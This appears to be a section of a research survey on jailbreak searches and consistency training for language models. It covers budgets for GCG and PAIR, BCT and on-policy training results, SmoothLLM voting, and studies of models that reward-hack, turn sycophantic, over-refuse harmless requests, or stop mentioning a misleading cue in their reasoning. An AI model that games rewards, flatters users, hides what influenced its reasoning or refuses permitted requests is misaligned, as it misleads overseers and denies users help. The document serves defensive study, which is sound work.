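Most test sets are too small to detect modest improvements. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 42% and 58%. The margin is wider on 50 requests. The loss-guided search's lead over TAP-T on Llama-2-7B, 60% to 48%, could easily be due to chance.

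### A fair test

A fair experiment would run several searches that start from the same harmful requests, make the same kinds of changes to a prompt, and differ only in how they choose those changes. One search would use an inconsistency signal, another the loss or a similar attack signal, and a third would choose at random. The experimenters would need the random search to tell whether the signal helped or the changes would have worked as well without it. They would set any thresholds on separate requests before the test began.

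The searches need equal budgets, measured by more than the number of queries. Beyer and colleagues estimate that GCG with its default settings makes about 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes through the target model for each request, but needs only one full reply, at the end. PAIR can take 60 replies from the target and 60 prompts from the attacker, or about 60,000 forward passes if each is 500 tokens long. The experiment should therefore record queries, computing time and the use of helper models, and report how many failures each search had found at every stage of its budget.

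A search can exploit its judge's mistakes, so a different judge should evaluate the final results. Beyer and colleagues recommend that people also check a sample of about 100 replies for each new method. These reviewers should see both the original request and the final prompt, so that they can discard cases in which rewording removed the harm, but they shouldn't know which search produced each case. To separate lucky successes from reliable ones, the experimenters could sample ten new replies to each successful prompt and report how many are harmful.

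The number of requests needed depends on how small a difference in success rate the comparison is meant to detect. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 40% one requires about 350 requests per search. Fewer may be enough if every search attacks the same requests. Each search should run several times with different random seeds.

Counting distinct failures is harder. A human player would see the Go attacks that used a ring as one weakness, but they were several separate weaknesses in the defended programs. The experimenters could ask people to group the successful prompts by the trick they use. They could also train a copy of the model to resist one group and see which other prompts stop working.

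A comparison of inconsistency-guided and attack-driven searches should also include the number of failures that both found. If the inconsistency-guided search finds 20 failures and the attack-driven search misses 15 of them, running both may be worthwhile, even if the attack-driven search finds 40.

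## What happens to the signal when models are trained to be consistent?

Developers can train a model on the contradictions that testers find. If a model refuses a plainly worded harmful request but answers a disguised version, the refusal shows how it should have replied to the disguised version. Consistency training uses such pairs to teach the model to treat the disguised request like the plain one. Searches for contradictions should then find fewer of them, but a tester can't tell from this whether the failures have gone too.

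### Learning from the reply to the plain request

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models to be consistent. They disguised harmful requests from HarmBench, for example by adding a role-play. They then used inconsistency to select the training data, keeping only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model.

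Their more effective method was bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had developed to make models ignore misleading hints. The model first replies to the plain request. Further training then makes the same reply more likely after the disguised request x̃. If y₁, …, yₙ are the tokens of the reply, the training lowers

−Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x̃, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

GCG and BCT lower losses of the same form, but GCG changes the prompt to make words of agreement more likely, while BCT changes the model's weights to make a refusal more likely.

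Activation consistency training (ACT) instead penalises the squared difference between the model's internal activations as it reads each of the two prompts. The penalty covers only the final tokens that both prompts share.

BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests. The table shows averages over ClearHarm and a second set of attacks, and over two sets of harmless requests that sound alarming.

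| Training | Attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Irpan and colleagues report that ACT had almost no effect on harmless requests, so the lower figure for BCT probably reflects over-refusal, or refusing requests that the model should answer. The size of the effect is uncertain because the two harmless sets contain only 191 prompts. Some over-refusal is unsurprising because every target reply in the training data was a refusal, so a model could fit the data perfectly by refusing everything. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would fix this, but didn't test it.

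### Learning from the model's own attempts

BCT trains a model on replies that it wrote before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, train it on replies that it writes as it learns. They start with two copies of a model. The "teacher" never changes and sees the plain request, while the "student" sees the disguised one. The student writes a reply, and the program compares how likely each copy was to produce each token:

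log P_student(yₜ | x̃, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log P_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the student begins with "Sure", a word it gave a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave 0.001. The difference in log probability is log 600, or about 6.4, and training makes the word less likely. If the student begins with "Sorry", with a probability of 0.3 against the teacher's 0.9, the difference is about −1.1, and training makes the word more likely. The average difference over the student's replies is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two copies give the same probabilities.

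The training data were 100 HarmBench requests, each paired with a jailbroken version, mostly from public collections of PAIR attacks. The test used 100 other HarmBench requests with the same kind of attack. Han and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter attacker against each defended model using 15 of the test requests, then gave it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 others. The table shows attack success rates.

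| Model | Attack | Before training | BCT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | fixed | 31.6% | 0% | 0% |
| | trained attacker | 95% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | fixed | 37.8% | 4.1% | 0% |
| | trained attacker | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | fixed | 36.2% | 0% | 1.1% |
| | trained attacker | 94% | 0% | 0% |

Both methods stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, and on-policy training did better against the trained attacker on the two Qwen models. The size of that advantage is unclear because Han and colleagues give conflicting figures for BCT elsewhere in the paper.

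The gains came at a cost to the models' other abilities:

| Model | Training | Science questions | Mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| | BCT | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| | on-policy | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| | BCT | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| | on-policy | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | none | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
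| | BCT | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| | on-policy | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The paper's title promises minimal degradation, but on-policy training lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by about 20 percentage points in both science and mathematics. BCT left gpt-oss-20b almost unusable. It scored 3.5% on the science questions, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%. Its 0% attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of safety, because a model this impaired couldn't help with a crime even if it didn't refuse. Han and colleagues write that BCT caused much more over-refusal on this model, but they give no figure.

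The comparison may also be unfair to BCT. Han and colleagues trained it with ten times the learning rate of the on-policy method and went through the 100 examples five to nine times. Irpan and colleagues made one pass through a larger set.

### Have the failures gone?

The best evidence that consistency training removes failures is that the success rates come from judges who look for harmful answers. A model that had become consistent in giving harmful answers would score badly. Han and colleagues also tested the models on requests they hadn't seen before, so memorised refusals can't explain the result.

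It is less clear whether the training protects against new kinds of attack. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the training attacks and the fixed test attacks both used role-play and invented scenarios, and the trained attacker started from examples of the same type. Irpan and colleagues tested both familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks, but their headline figures don't separate the two.

The trained attacker may also have failed because constant refusals gave it too little feedback. Burzyński and colleagues avoided this problem by weakening their targets at first. Zero successes on 83 requests could mean that few jailbreaks remain, or that this attacker never learned to find them.

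Even perfect consistency training leaves some failures. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 harmful requests, each in a plain and a disguised form, and training makes the model treat every disguised request exactly like its plain version.

| Plain request | Disguised request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuses | refuses | 30 | 90 |
| refuses | answers | 60 | 0 |
| answers | refuses | 4 | 0 |
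| answers | answers | 6 | 10 |

The number of disguised requests that the model answers falls from 66 to 10, which is an improvement, and contradictions fall from 64 to 0. But the model now answers 10 requests in both plain and disguised form, up from 6, and comparing the two forms can't reveal any of them. Irpan and colleagues warn that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe in this way, so they trained only on requests that the model refused in plain form.

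Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven kinds of consistency training to open models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Some of the models exploited flaws in how a task is scored (reward hacking), and others agreed with users who were wrong (sycophancy). ACT reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs, by 55 percentage points on average. It reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs, and on average sycophancy rose by 19 points. BCT had similar effects, though its effect on sycophancy could be due to chance.

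Irpan and colleagues found that both methods reduce sycophancy, but Africa and Mani note that those experiments began with models that usually behaved well on plain prompts. Africa and Mani's own sycophantic models often showed the fault on plain prompts too, so the training copied it. They suggest more generally that consistency training suppresses brittle faults and strengthens stable ones. The result may not apply to most chatbots, because across the methods, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in Llama 3.1 base models but hardly changed in the versions trained to follow instructions.

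They also found that consistency training made models slightly more willing to answer harmful requests. The average score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs. Other kinds of further training can also weaken refusals, so the emphasis on consistency may not be the cause.

### When the model stops mentioning the cause

Training can also remove evidence from a model's written reasoning. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an added cue, which is text that favours a wrong answer. BCT teaches the model to reproduce the reply it gave without the cue, and that reply doesn't mention the cue. After BCT, when the cue switched a model's answer to the one it favoured, the model was much less likely to mention the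 cue.

This need not mean that the models were hiding anything. Imran and colleagues sampled one reply with the cue and one without, so some of the switches happened by chance. If training removes the switches that the cue caused, a larger share of the remaining switches are due to chance, and a reply has no influence from the cue to report in those cases. This explanation works less well for gpt-oss-20b, which switched about as often as before on types of cue that were not in its training data, but mentioned the cue less.

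Imran and colleagues propose training only on how often the model picks the favoured answer. Suppose it picks that answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without. The reward for each reply is

−(0.40 − 0.05) × (T − 0.40)

where T is 1 if the reply picks the favoured answer and 0 if not. Such a reply earns −0.21 and any other reply earns +0.14, whether or not it mentions the cue. This method, called rate matching, didn't significantly reduce mentions for any of the new types of cue. On the type used in training, however, gpt-oss-20b did mention the cue less.

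### Does one kind of consistency bring others?

A consistent model would satisfy many rules, but a developer can train on only a few of them. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues looked for side effects by changing the instructions to their forecasting models, as an easier substitute for training. In one version, they told the model to write down the opposite question and answer both together. In another, they told it to restate the question in a standard form first. The table shows strong violations, as in their main tests.

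| Model | Instructions | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| | opposite question | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| | standard form | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4 | original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| | opposite question | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| | standard form | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |

Considering the opposite question made both models more consistent on negation but less consistent on paraphrases. GPT-4's paraphrase violations rose only from 13 to 18 of 104 questions, though, which could be chance. Fluri and colleagues call the result a small bit of evidence that improving one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve others. The standard form didn't help with paraphrases, the check it was meant for.

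More recent experiments with actual training also found limited transfer. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared BCT, ACT, rate matching and a method that matches attention patterns on two models, one with 2 billion weights and one with 8 billion. The training used one type of cue, a suggested answer such as "I believe the answer is B", always placed before the question. All four methods made the models follow this cue less, but had a weaker effect on five other types of cue. BCT barely changed how often the larger model followed those five.

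Moving the cue often undid the effect of the training. When the cue came at the end of the prompt, ACT and the attention method reduced cue-following by less than a tenth, and BCT made the larger model follow the cue more than it had before training. Rate matching on the larger model depended least on the cue's position. A tester who kept the cue where it had been in training would have missed most of the remaining contradictions.

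In another case, the training seemed more effective than it was. After rate matching, the smaller model answered D to 54% of questions even without a cue. A model that always answers D appears to resist every cue for A, B or C, just as a forecaster who always answers 50% passes the negation check. Under a stricter count that accounted for this bias toward D, rate matching removed only 10% of the smaller model's cue-following when the cue was at the end of the prompt.

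Gupta and colleagues also examined a few attention heads that carry the cue's influence to the answer. When they reset the activity of these heads to what it was without the cue, 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors disappeared. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. So the training had weakened the cue's influence without removing the mechanism behind it.

The models' willingness to follow correct cues also fell, by about as much as their willingness to follow wrong ones. All four methods reward ignoring the cue, whether or not it is right. Varying the cue's position during training made BCT work when the cue came at the end of the prompt, but on the larger model it halved the effect when the cue came at the front.

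Training a model to resist some types of cue can even make it more likely to follow others. In Imran and colleagues' experiment, BCT made gpt-oss-20b significantly more likely to follow the only new type of cue that involved several turns of conversation.

### Consistency within a single reply

A different kind of consistency can make models less safe. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) study a language model's tendency to continue in line with what it has already written in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They call this autoregressive consistency, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. Their strict definition requires that, for a given kind of text, the probability of the next token approaches 1 as the model continues the text.

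They measured this on two Llama base models, using 256 harmful requests, each with a ready-made refusal and a ready-made harmful reply. For both kinds of reply, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few tokens, then levelled off well below 1. But they point out that even 0.5 is high for one exact token, since many other wordings would usually work.

This tendency keeps ordinary replies coherent, but it also means that once a reply contains some harmful text, the model tends to add more. Lyu and colleagues report that this can happen even after a long refusal.

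They also use it to explain why safety training mostly affects a reply's first few tokens. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the training signal for that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. A refusal's first token might have a probability of 0.05, which gives a signal of 0.95. A later token with a probability of 0.99 gives a signal of 0.01, so training hardly changes how the model continues from there. The contrast is smaller at the measured probabilities, because a later token with a probability of 0.5 still gives a signal of 0.5.

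A model's replies can each be internally consistent and still contradict one another. If a model opens with a refusal half the time and always continues as it began, each reply is consistent, but ten replies to the same request will usually include both full refusals and full answers. Developers should also want some inconsistency within replies, because a model that has started to answer a harmful request should stop. Lyu and colleagues propose training models to break off harmful replies like this.

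A tester could save tokens by comparing only the openings of replies, since the opening usually determines the rest. But she would miss replies that change direction later.

### Voting over altered copies

A developer can also use inconsistency to protect a model without retraining it. SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, works as follows:

1. Make several copies of the user's prompt and randomly change some characters in each.
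2. Run the model on every copy and classify each reply as a refusal or a compliant answer.
3. Take a majority vote, and return one of the replies from the winning side.

The method relies on the fragility of attacks such as GCG, whose suffixes often stop working when a few characters change. A majority vote over 11 altered copies of a prompt returns a harmful answer only 1.2% of the time if each copy has a 20% chance of drawing one, but 98.8% of the time if that chance is 80%. Jailbreaks in fluent language, such as those PAIR produces, may well survive a few typing errors because the request remains readable, so the vote should offer less protection against them.

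Voting also hides disagreement from anyone who sees only the final reply. If a jailbreak has a 20% chance of succeeding on each copy, two replies from the undefended model would differ 32% of the time, and two from the voting system about 2% of the time. The developer can still see the individual votes and could treat a split vote as a warning. An outside tester would find few contradictions, and only jailbreaks that succeed on most of the altered copies would still work.
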